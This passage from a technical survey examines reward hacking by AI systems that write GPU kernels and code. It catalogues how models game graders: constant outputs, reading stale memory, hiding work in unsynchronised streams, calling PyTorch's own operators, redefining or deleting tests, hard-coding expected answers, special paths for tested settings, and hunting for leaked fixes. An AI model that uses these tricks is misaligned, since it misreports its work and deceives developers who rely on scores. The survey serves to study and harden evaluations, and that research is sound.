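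Averaging many random values can also make the correct answer nearly constant. Suppose a kernel computes the mean squared difference between two arrays, each with a million independent standard normal numbers. The expected answer is 2. Each squared difference has a standard deviation of about 2.83, so the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.003. KernelBench's original tolerance at 2 is 0.03, roughly ten times as large, so a kernel that always returns 2 passes practically every time. Doubling both arrays would raise the answer to 8, but tests that only draw new inputs from the same distribution don't reveal this dependence. METR repaired some tasks of this kind by making the variance of the inputs random.

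### The KernelBench repairs

The Scaling Intelligence Lab responded to METR's review when it released version 0.1 of the benchmark. Its rule was to replace a task only if it could not be repaired. It kept tasks with aggressive reductions or apparently redundant operations if they reflected standard practice, such as classification, or exposed non-trivial edge cases. A fair argument for this is that real networks contain steps that look wasteful, and kernel writers have to deal with them.

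The lab patched the rest. Among the single operations, it fixed loss functions with badly shaped inputs and removed multiplications that had pushed outputs close to zero. It replaced two tasks, a product over many numbers and a cosine-similarity loss. Among the operation sequences, it reordered steps that cancelled one another. For example, a softmax after an average over everything always gives 1, and a second normalisation had no effect. The recurrent networks had carried hidden values over from one call to the next, so the lab changed them to take those values as inputs and return them as outputs.

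The lab's stated aim was for every task to produce outputs that vary with the input and stay in a range that suits the tolerances. The softmax over 393,216 numbers does not meet this aim. Another of the lab's improvements may work against it, because version 0.1 enlarged many inputs to make running times measurable, and this makes softmax outputs smaller wherever it lengthens a row.

### Wafer's 104.89× kernel

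One repair to the dropout task whose answer was always 1 seems to have led to a well-documented false accept. Removing the mean before that task's softmax leaves a linear layer (a matrix multiplication plus a bias), dropout and a softmax over a full row. In January 2026, Wafer described a kernel that its AI agent had written for a task with exactly these three steps, on an AMD MI300X chip. The kernel fused all three steps, and the grader accepted it with a speedup of 104.89.

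The kernel exceeded the chip's limit of 65,536 bytes of shared memory, the small, fast store that a group of threads uses together. One row of 16,384 numbers at 4 bytes each filled that limit exactly. The agent had also declared two arrays of 32 numbers, one for finding the row's maximum and one for its sum, which added 128 bytes each and brought the total to 65,792. Version 6 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, launched the kernel anyway, and according to Wafer, reads and writes to the two small arrays then went to uninitialised memory. The kernel returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds.

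The garbage passed because the right answers were so small. With 16,384 classes, the average softmax output is

1 / 16,384 ≈ 0.00006

and Wafer's tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times as large. All zeros would pass unless some class had a probability more than 16 times the average. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would catch the zeros, but a kernel that writes 1/16,384 everywhere would pass that check as well.

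Long rows alone don't guarantee that a wrong answer will pass. If the numbers entering the softmax had followed a standard normal distribution, the largest output in a row would typically have been about 0.002, and an all-zero answer would have failed. The linear layer here must have produced flatter rows than that, since Wafer describes the garbage output that passed as nearly uniform.

Dropout makes the tolerance harder to set. In training mode, even a working version of the kernel would drop different elements than the reference does, producing differences about as large as the outputs themselves. A tolerance tight enough to reject garbage output could therefore reject a correct kernel too.

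Wafer noticed the problem because the speed looked impossible, and the post compares it with the chip's peak. The multiplication needs

128 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 34.4 billion multiply-and-add steps

Doing that in 0.020 milliseconds means about 1.7 quadrillion steps a second. AMD's data sheet gives the chip's 32-bit peak as 163.4 trillion operations a second, so by Wafer's own count the kernel ran at about 10 times that peak, not the roughly 1,000 times Wafer reported. The KernelBench team counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as is usual when comparing with a peak figure, which gives a ratio of about 21.

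| | Least possible time | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 68.7 billion operations at 163.4 trillion a second | 0.42 ms | 0.020 ms |
| Memory: 1.07 GB of weights at 5.3 TB a second | 0.20 ms | 0.020 ms |

The memory row uses the bandwidth in AMD's product brief. It doesn't depend on how one counts operations, and it also rules the result out. So Wafer's conclusion holds, but by a factor of 10 to 21 instead of 1,000. The reported speedup implies that the PyTorch version took about 2.1 milliseconds, so a 32-bit kernel doing all the work could have been at most about 5 times as fast.

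Judging by these numbers, the explanation in the post also seems incomplete. Corrupted maxima and sums would make the output wrong, but the kernel would still have to do the multiplication. It can't have done that in 0.020 milliseconds, so most of the computation probably never ran.

When Wafer tested the kernel again on ROCm 6.4, it still passed the existing checks. It crashed immediately on ROCm 7, which rejects requests for too much shared memory. Wafer then added the repeat-run check discussed earlier, which catches garbage that changes between runs.

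### Rules that let some elements fail

KernelBench requires every element of the output to pass. Some graders are more lenient, because a kernel that is sound overall can still have a few large discrepancies, especially in low-precision formats. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that tests kernels across different hardware, counts an element as a match if it is within both an absolute and a relative tolerance, and passes a test case if a required share of the elements match.

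Suppose a test requires 95% of the elements to match, the task is relu(x−2), and the inputs are standard normal. Only 2.3% of the correct outputs are non-zero, so a kernel that returns all zeros matches on the other 97.7% and passes, although it gets every non-zero answer wrong. The inputs are varied enough, and the kernel would still pass with a per-element tolerance of zero. The same thing can happen whenever most of the correct output is one repeated value, as in an array that is mostly padding.

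For kernels whose errors come mainly from low precision, *KernelShift* uses a different measure, the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio:

SQNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ r_i² / Σ (y_i − r_i)² )

Here r_i is a number in the reference output and y_i is the corresponding number in the new output. The result is in decibels and has to reach a set minimum for the kernel to pass. An error of 1% on every number gives 40 decibels.

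If every y_i is 0, the two sums are equal and the SQNR is exactly 0 decibels, however small the correct answers are. Any minimum above 0 therefore rejects an all-zero output, both for relu(x−2) on normal inputs and for the longest softmax. A well-chosen constant scores higher. Writing 1/n everywhere for a long softmax row with uniform inputs between 0 and 1 scores about 11 decibels, so the minimum has to be comfortably above that. The measure also fails if the correct output is all zeros, because the numerator is then zero.

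### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of constant output came from the AI CUDA Engineer, a system the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used several language models to translate PyTorch code into kernels for NVIDIA chips, then repeatedly rewrite the best ones to make them faster. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. They also released about 30,000 kernels, about 17,000 of which had passed the correctness test.

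The claimed median speedup of 1.52 was modest, but the announcement drew attention for "speedups as high as 10—100x", as quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025). Outsiders tested the kernels and could not reproduce the claimed gains. By 24 February the company had conceded, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The revised report says this happened in "a small percentage of cases", credits a Twitter user with discovering the exploit, and says the company has since strengthened its grader.

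Critics also said that some kernels just wrote a constant, and that this worked because the evaluation used only one set of inputs. The company's own publications support the first claim.

Among the fused operations that the February report highlights, the highest speedup is 112.45, for a task that applies a 3D convolution, a group normalisation and a mean. An appendix to the report includes a kernel for this task. The kernel's GPU code averages the normalisation layer's bias values and copies the result to every position in the output, without ever receiving the input data.

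This is correct under one condition. Group normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers so that each group of channels has a mean of 0, then multiplies each channel c by a weight w_c and adds a bias b_c. If m_c is the channel's mean before that last step, the final mean over C channels is

(1/C) · Σ (w_c · m_c + b_c)

In a newly created PyTorch layer, every weight is 1, so the m_c terms cancel within each group, leaving only the average bias. Training changes the weights, so the terms no longer cancel and the kernel is wrong. Lange and colleagues wrote that they had checked their top kernels "over a range of inputs", but exposing this error would have required the grader to vary the weights.

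A second printed kernel, from the same company's September 2025 paper, is presented by Lange and colleagues as an example of cheating. The task averages the output of a convolution over its channels, adds a bias, and applies softmax, tanh and a scaling factor. The averaging leaves only one number per position for the softmax, so the softmax always gives 1 and the final answer is always tanh(1), about 0.762, times the scaling factor. The kernel writes that value and is listed at 123.6 times PyTorch's speed. Its code still contains the convolution loops but never uses their result, and compilers normally delete such code. This constant is correct for all finite inputs and weights, so no correctness test could have rejected the kernel.

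The critics' explanation is therefore mostly wrong for these two kernels, since more random inputs would have caught neither. It may come from a real limitation described in the September paper. KernelBench tests each task with a single configuration of input shapes and settings, although the input values change between trials.

In the September paper, researchers also applied filters modelled on METR's to the 200 single operations and short sequences in the original KernelBench. They found 22 tasks whose outputs varied by less than 0.01 when the random inputs changed. They also flagged dozens of tasks for inefficient or redundant reference code. Leaving out all the flagged tasks cut their new system's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49.

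## Passing without doing the computation, and why training finds such programs

A program that returns a constant passes when the grader's checks don't distinguish that constant from the right answer. Other programs return the right answer, but the new kernel didn't compute it or the timer didn't measure the work. A tighter tolerance can't catch these programs because their output contains no error.

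### Leaving the work to PyTorch

The simplest way to pass is to call the PyTorch operator that the kernel was meant to replace. In early experiments with small models, Baronio and colleagues often saw programs that copied the reference code. Others put a custom kernel in a try block and ran PyTorch's version if the kernel failed to compile or crashed. (This doesn't rescue a kernel that runs and returns wrong numbers, because wrong numbers raise no error.) Some programs defined a class with a custom kernel, then replaced it with an empty class that inherited everything from the reference. In KernelBench's naming, the replacement would be:

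```python
class ModelNew(Model):
    pass
```

All of these programs are correct on every input. Users would get the right answers at PyTorch's speed, so the harm is mainly to the score. Under Baronio and colleagues' formula, a copy of the reference scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel with one small bug scores 0. A copy shouldn't count towards fast_1, which requires a speedup above 1, but timing noise can raise an identical program's measured speedup to 1.003. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster code for NVIDIA chips and counted only speedups above 1.01.

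*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six types of hack from work on kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code:

| Type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own operator |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch's operator, then passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
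| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards the result |
| Ghost optimisation | Contains a custom kernel, but a condition always sends the program to PyTorch's operator |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

A rule that every program must contain a custom kernel would catch only the baseline type. Checking that the program launches a kernel would also catch ghost optimisations and forgotten kernels, but not a kernel that copies its input, adds zeros or produces a result that nobody uses.

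AutoTriton, an earlier kernel-writing model, received no reward in training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. *Dr. Kernel* reports that about 10% of the released model's programs for KernelBench's single-operation tasks were still hacks. One program in the paper declares a kernel for layer normalisation but never calls it. It also skips the real computation when the network is in training mode, PyTorch's default, so it looks faster than it is.

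KernelBench lets a program replace only some of the operations, so using PyTorch for the rest isn't necessarily a bypass. On the operation-sequence tasks, Baronio and colleagues' stronger model fused steps that need little computation, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers responded by giving 0 to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators, so a program that KernelBench allows can count as a hack under their rule.

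*Dr. Kernel* calls this behaviour "lazy optimization" and treats it as a separate problem from hacking. In one example, the custom kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the program's GPU time, compared with 86.15% for the custom kernels in a better program. The training method adds this share to the reward, which encourages the model to work on the slow parts.

### Reading an answer that is already in memory

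PyTorch can allocate a kernel's output array without clearing it, and the new array often occupies memory just freed from an older array. The old numbers stay there until something overwrites them.

KernelBench's original grader ran the reference immediately before the new kernel. Baronio and colleagues found that the new kernel's output array could reuse the memory that held the reference's output. Suppose the output has a million numbers and the kernel computes only the first 600,000. If the array reuses that memory, the other 400,000 are still the reference's answers, so the kernel passes. A kernel that wrote nothing could also pass, and it would run even faster.

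This can happen by accident, for example if a kernel launches too few threads to cover the array. Baronio and colleagues fixed the fault by running the new kernel before the reference. The memory may still hold an answer from an earlier trial, but that trial used a different input, so the old answer should pass only if the correct answer hardly changes from one input to the next.

Li and colleagues saw a related trick, in which a program saved each result under the memory address of its input. When a new input arrived at the same address, the program returned the old result. This should fail whenever the input has changed, but in a few cases the old and new answers differed by less than the tolerance. If a grader uses the same input for all its timed runs, the saved answer is correct and the measured time is only that of the lookup.

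### Moving work outside the timed region

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Operations in one stream run in order, while operations in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer placed a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them.

Li and colleagues found that their model's programs created extra streams and ran the computation there. The main stream had almost no work, so it reached the end marker while the other streams were still running. The grader waited for the whole GPU to finish before comparing the output with the reference, so the output it checked was complete. If such a program needed 2 milliseconds and the main stream reached the end marker after 0.02 milliseconds, the program's measured speed would be 100 times its real speed.

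In the system's initial version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this fault, producing an artificial overall speedup of 18 times. Li and colleagues repaired the timer by making the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end time. With that repair and other safeguards, the published system has a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

Lazy evaluation also postpones the work until after timing ends. The program returns an object that looks like an array but contains only the inputs and instructions for the calculation. The calculation runs when the grader reads the object to check the answer. GitHub users discovered this method, and Li and colleagues now require an ordinary array with its own memory.

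Their model also learned to reduce settings such as the batch size so the program had less to compute. They had already raised the number of random inputs in the correctness test from 5 to 1,000, but the extra inputs can't expose a program that moves its work to another stream, because its output is correct on all 1,000.

### The argument that optimisation finds these programs

The argument that reinforcement learning and automated search will arrive at bypasses has four premises:

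1. The grader gives high scores to some programs that don't do the required work.
2. Some of these programs are easier to write than a real solution, or score higher.
3. The model writes at least one of them during the training or search.
4. Training makes high-scoring programs more likely, or the search keeps them.

If all four are true, bypasses should become more common during training, and a search may well select one as its winner. This can happen without any intention to cheat.

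The stream and memory tricks show that the original KernelBench grader gave high scores to such programs. Each repair blocks one way of passing without doing the computation, and the argument would not apply to a grader with no faults left.

### Why a bypass can earn more than an honest attempt

Baronio and colleagues argue that hacking usually appears when a task is too hard for the model. If the model can't write a correct kernel, a copy of the reference may be the only attempt that earns anything. The training method then magnifies that success. It compares each attempt with others at the same task:

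A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward and A_i is its advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If k of n attempts earn the same reward and the rest earn 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of

A = √((n − k) / k)

The size of the reward cancels out of the advantage. With 16 attempts, a lone success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of only 1.

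The table gives constructed examples, scored with Baronio and colleagues' formula. A kernel that does the computation twice as fast as PyTorch scores 2.3, and a program with a false 18-fold speedup scores 18.3.

| Group of 16 attempts | Advantage of the bypass | Advantage of each honest kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy of the reference, 15 failures | 3.9 | none present |
| 1 copy of the reference, 8 honest kernels, 7 failures | 0.06 | 0.96 |
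| 1 stream trick, 8 honest kernels, 7 failures | 3.7 | 0.001 |

Training therefore does little to reinforce copying the reference in a more capable model, because the model's genuine kernels score higher. This fits Baronio and colleagues' decision to switch from small models to the stronger QwQ-32B. But greater capability doesn't stop training from reinforcing a timing trick that outscores every genuine kernel. In the last row, eight good kernels get almost no reinforcement because the false speedup raises the average score so much.

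Capping the reward reduces this effect. *Dr. Kernel* gives 1 for correctness plus the speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. The stream trick would earn 4 and a legitimate kernel twice as fast as PyTorch would earn 3, so the trick would still earn more, but not enough to make the reward for legitimate work negligible.

### Whether the model ever writes one

Training can reinforce only what the model writes, so no reward, however large, will make a bypass more common if the model never produces it. But a bypass can be very rare at first and still be reinforced.

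Aria Wong's experiment in *Steering RL Training* (2025) used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and a set of programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each answer. If an answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so the model could write a test that always passed. The prompt included the function's name but did not describe the loophole.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. This was enough for the model to discover the loophole, and it was hacking after about 80 to 100 steps. When training ended at step 200, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

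Wong also trained the model on the same problems without the loophole, and it hacked about 0% of the time. This is strong evidence that rewarding the loophole caused the behaviour. But the experiment makes hacking easy to learn, because one trick works on every problem. In a single run with a prompt that explained the test function in more detail, the hacking rate was about 21%.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that many models don't discover a loophole by themselves. In their task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can change the target or make the test always pass. The training reward depends on the test, while the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original problem.

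Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was available to them.

The result changed when the researchers began by training the resistant models on examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept only the examples that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, but the cheating examples also passed and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained.

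After this preparation, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached rates of 80% to 90%, then over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of hacks in the training data mattered by training three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking later with the 5% mixture. Llama3.2-3B's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with every mixture, so cleaner data only delayed hacking in that model. Qwen2.5-3B's rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture, compared with 45% to 52% with the other two.

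The examples may also teach a particular method of hacking. After training on o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without any examples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach.

A kernel dataset could carry hacks in the same way. If developers train a new model on every program that a faulty grader accepts, the model may start out writing bypasses that it would otherwise rarely have tried.

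In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking with reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. That could explain the contrast with Wong's result for Qwen3-4B, which needed to learn only one exploit. In supervised training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised hacking much more readily.

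### Training with and without a check

*Dr. Kernel* describes a kernel-training environment that records which Triton kernels each program launches. If a program launches none in either training or evaluation mode, the environment marks it incorrect and gives it no reward.

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check, then applied the check to both when measuring results. Rewarding hacks limited the model's real progress. When it was trained without the check, the share of tasks with a genuine kernel faster than PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 steps, whereas with the check the share kept rising well beyond that point.

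For the larger 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the check, the hacking rate on the operation-sequence tasks fell from about 20% to 3%. On the single-operation tasks, its rate was 1.7%, compared with roughly 10% for AutoTriton, although the two models also differ in size and training. These figures may be too low if they rely on the same check, because it would miss a program that launches a kernel to copy its input.

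A check that misses some hacks can leave an incentive to keep trying. In Wong's experiment, an answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. In one version, a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy removed the 3 points whenever it detected a hack. The average reward for a hack was then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5. Hacking was still the better choice on a problem that the model couldn't solve, and with this penalty it would remain so under any monitor that missed even a few hacks. One of the runs with this monitor ended in widespread hacking. A heavier penalty that reduced the reward for a detected hack to −0.5 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1. But if the monitor sometimes flagged honest answers as hacks, those answers would also be punished more heavily.

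With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while leaving detected hacks out of the training data let it rise to 0.9%. No successful hack contributed to training, but the model increasingly wrote correct answers that also replaced the tests, and those answers stayed in the data.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses the same kind of coding task and adds medical conversations where flattering the user earns part of the reward. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit both, so the effect isn't limited to code.

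Khalifa and colleagues report that hacking learned on the arithmetic puzzles also transferred to ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode dataset. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to find answers that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed results that would pass only those tests. Because the measurement depends on how well GPT-5-nano distinguishes cheating from clumsy but honest answers, they checked its judgements.

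### Search without training

A search can favour bypasses even if the model never changes. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) gave 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, a model received the best kernel so far, along with its speed and correctness on several configurations (choices of settings such as the problem size or the modulus used for arithmetic). The model then proposed a new version, which the search kept if it scored higher.

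After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winning kernel on a held-out configuration not used in scoring. Nobody told the models to game the benchmark, and the instructions asked for code that worked with any settings. Of the 53 kernels that beat the starting version by at least 5%, 16 failed to keep that gain on the held-out configuration. Ten were slower than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers.

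| Kernel | Speedup on tested configurations | Speedup on held-out configuration | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a cryptographic proof step (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 | 0.90 | Only the tested degree, 2, had a fast path |
| 3D Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95 | 0.23 | Other sizes used a slow fallback |
| Binary-field multiplication (Opus 4.7) | 2.10 | 0.34 | A rewritten subroutine ran out of registers in a heavier setting |
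| Cryptographic lookup proof (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5 | wrong answer | Code for the untested case used a wrong constant |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (Opus 4.7) | 10.6 | wrong answer | The code covered only dimensions 8, 16 and 32 |
| Wave simulation (Opus 4.7) | 1.26 | 1.00 | The memory was already at its speed limit |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a method for drawing random samples, so the fifth row is a real case of an AI-written sampler that passed its grader and was wrong elsewhere. The Fourier transform comes from Gallego's earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (2026), which points out that a person merging such a kernel would see only the favourable score. They would expect the Fourier transform to run about three times as fast, but it would run four times slower.

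Some models openly described what they were doing. Opus 4.7 called its path for degree 2 "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified a special path by saying that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The sumcheck instructions prohibited hardcoding the settings. The winning kernel met this rule by reading the degree at runtime, then checking whether it was 2.

The 30% failure rate (16 of 53) includes kernels that weren't gaming the tests. By Gallego's classification, nine of the 16 were tuned for the tested configurations at the expense of others, two gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run, and three used methods that suited only the test data. The other two, including the wave simulation, were real improvements with no room to show a gain. Excluding those two lowers the rate to 26% (14 of 53).

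The rate also misses some gaming. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels had a special path for it but counted as successes because they passed. When Gallego removed the information and ran the searches again, all four special paths disappeared. For GPT-5.5's kernel on one of these tasks, the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. But hiding a configuration doesn't help much if it is easy to guess. One model added a path for a standard 256-bit hash size without any prompting.

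Gallego also proves that a search can inflate a score even if the only feedback is whether a new program beat the old one. Suppose that two types of configuration are equally common in real use, but the tests happen to include five of one and two of the other. A program that is faster on the overrepresented type and slower by the same amount on the other has an unchanged average in real use, but a higher test score. One comparison is enough to find out which type to favour. With m equally common types and N randomly chosen tests, where N is at least 4m, m/2 comparisons can raise the expected test score by at least

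(σ/8) · √(m/N)

without changing the true average at all. Here σ is the amount by which the program's score rises on a favoured type and falls on the other.

Gallego's guarantee requires about 530 configurations for 95% confidence that ten rounds of this minimal feedback inflated a score by no more than a tenth of its full range. The benchmark typically used three configurations and gave the models much more detailed feedback.

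The proof assumes that programs can recognise the type of configuration, which is easy when a kernel receives the settings as inputs. It shows that a strategy for inflating the score exists, but not that a language model will find it. In the experiments, 37 of the 53 winning kernels kept their gains on the held-out tests. On the cryptographic lookup task, some kept speedups of 4.8 to 27 times even though the held-out test used a different number system.

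Chance also affects which bypass a search finds. The main study ran each combination of task and model once, on a single type of Apple chip. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches, the new winning kernel for sumcheck was again about 11% slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration, but it used a different check to detect the tested settings. The repeated search on binary-field multiplication produced no winning kernel.

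## Telling a reward hack from overfitting or an honest mistake

A false accept shows that the grader was wrong about a program, but not why a human or AI wrote the program that way. The failures in Gallego's kernels had several causes, from special paths for the tested settings to a wrong constant in code that the search never ran. The cause matters because a developer can fix a bug and move on, but has reason to recheck everything else a model wrote if it knowingly fooled the grader.

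### One sampler, four explanations

Suppose a token sampler always returns the most likely token. It still passes a frequency test with a loose threshold.

The cause could be a bug. If a mistake in a Gumbel sampler leaves all the random noise at zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, even though its author meant to sample randomly and wrote most of the code to do so.

A search could produce the same kernel by overfitting. If nearly all the test distributions are peaked, a version without the random noise runs faster and still passes, so the search keeps it. The model's reasoning may never have covered flat distributions.

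The task might even allow this, because a request for "the next token" could mean greedy decoding, a standard way to run a language model that always takes the most likely token. Or the model may have read the grader and inferred from the threshold that it could skip the sampling.

These kernels all return the same tokens, so no test of the output can distinguish them. A flat distribution would show that the kernel doesn't sample, which is enough to reject it but doesn't explain the cause. The source code helps a little, since a noise array that is never filled suggests a bug. Any other evidence has to come from the record of how the model worked or from running the model again with different instructions.

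### Definitions with and without intent

Several definitions of reward hacking require only a gap between score and goal. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging in training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating the task's intent. This means the intent of whoever set the task, and the definition doesn't depend on what the model knew.

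This kind of definition suits training because reinforcement learning computes a program's advantage from its reward alone. A sampler whose noise is accidentally zero gets the same reinforcement as one written to fool the grader. If the mistake keeps earning rewards, the model can learn to repeat it.

Taken literally, though, the definition covers every bug that a test misses, including those caused by a programmer's carelessness. It also leaves out attempts that fail. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model tested still looked for it. The models searched the repository's history for the official fix, then the database in which the version-control program git stores its files, and then the file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests.

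None of this could raise a score, so there was no gap to measure. Gui defines a reward hack by its method, as trying to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which fits Baronio and colleagues' view that hacking appears where honest work fails. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, but the traces don't show where the models learned it.

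A definition based on method needs detailed rules about which methods are fair. Under the rubric for AI judges in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a software agent may read the project's history up to the version it was given, but may not download the fix from the original project's website. Writing the fix from memory also counts as cheating. Code that a model remembers can be identical to code that it works out, so the judge has to read the model's reasoning, which means that even a definition based on method can depend on evidence about what the model was thinking.

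The strictest definition of reward hacking requires the model to know that the user wouldn't accept what it is doing. This is what people usually mean by cheating, and it is the hardest to establish. Tests can often show whether the score is wrong, but showing that the model knew requires separate evidence, so it makes sense to treat these as two questions.

### Shortcuts that a task allows

Replacing mean(softmax(x)) with 1/n is the easiest case to defend, because no held-out test could fail it. The only problem is that the score doesn't reflect the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. If the instructions had required the kernel to compute the softmax, the replacement would break that rule.

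Sakana AI's group-normalisation kernel is harder to judge. It returns the average bias, which is correct only when every weight is 1. A model could produce the same code through algebra that mistakenly omits this condition, or by exploiting the fact that the test never changes the weights.

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, includes a case where a complete and accurate answer still counts as a hack. One task concerns the exponential function in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. GPT-5 precomputed the results for all 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns and looked them up. The GSO team calls the patch reward gaming because it replaces NumPy's public function with a wrapper that speeds up one path used by the tests and discards other features of the original. Precomputing is an ordinary optimisation, but the lost features seem to justify the verdict.

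In Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), *CUDA Beaver*, the output is also correct and the speed is what goes missing. Their benchmark has 213 broken programs for NVIDIA chips, each with its error messages and a single file that the model may edit. The model gets up to five attempts. Sometimes it passes by replacing the broken fast kernel with a simple slow one, which the researchers call "repair by degeneration". To expose this, they count a repair as a pass only if

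correct and speedup ≥ p

where p is 0.7 by default. Varying the evaluation settings moved the scores of the seven tested models by as much as 40 percentage points, and the researchers highlight the speed requirement as a cause of sharp drops. That figure isn't the share of degenerate repairs. The values of p run from 0 to 1.5, and at 1.5 even a repair that keeps up with the reference fails for not being faster.

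Whether a slow repair is a hack depends on what the user asked for. An engineer might replace a crashing kernel with a slow one until somebody finds the fault. Li, Fazzini and colleagues define the failure by its result, so a model that tried hard to find the bug and then fell back on safe code counts the same as one that never tried. The message that comes with the repair would be useful evidence, because a model that writes "I couldn't find the fault, so this version is slower" has disclosed both the unsolved fault and the slowdown.

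### Held-out tests and edited test files

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several kinds of evidence with human review. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, each in a folder with a solution file, test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder, so it could hard-code the expected answers or rewrite the tests. For each problem, the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

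Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, outright hacking was rare:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic, not a general solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
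| Expected answers hard-coded | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Test script rewritten before the final run | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Tests removed after a pass | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution handles many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, Claude Code wrote a program that searched every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. Gabor and colleagues class heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacks, since some may be the model's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve. Counting heuristics raises Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

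Held-out tests gave useful but imperfect evidence of reward hacking. Across all 154 problems, the three agents produced 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts, of which three used correct but slow algorithms and one missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so a program that fails many is more suspicious, though four cases are too few for a rule.

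Passing the held-out tests also didn't rule out a reward hack. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test because the benchmark's test cases were badly distributed. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs on the unambiguous problems failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing programs would have missed them.

Gemini CLI's edits to test files had more than one explanation, even though such edits seem like stronger evidence of a hack. Five times it deleted test files after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up, and gained nothing by it. Once it rewrote the test script, citing a problem with the script's handling of input and output, and also removed the time limit. The researchers counted this as hacking, although the submitted solution was correct and also passed the original script.

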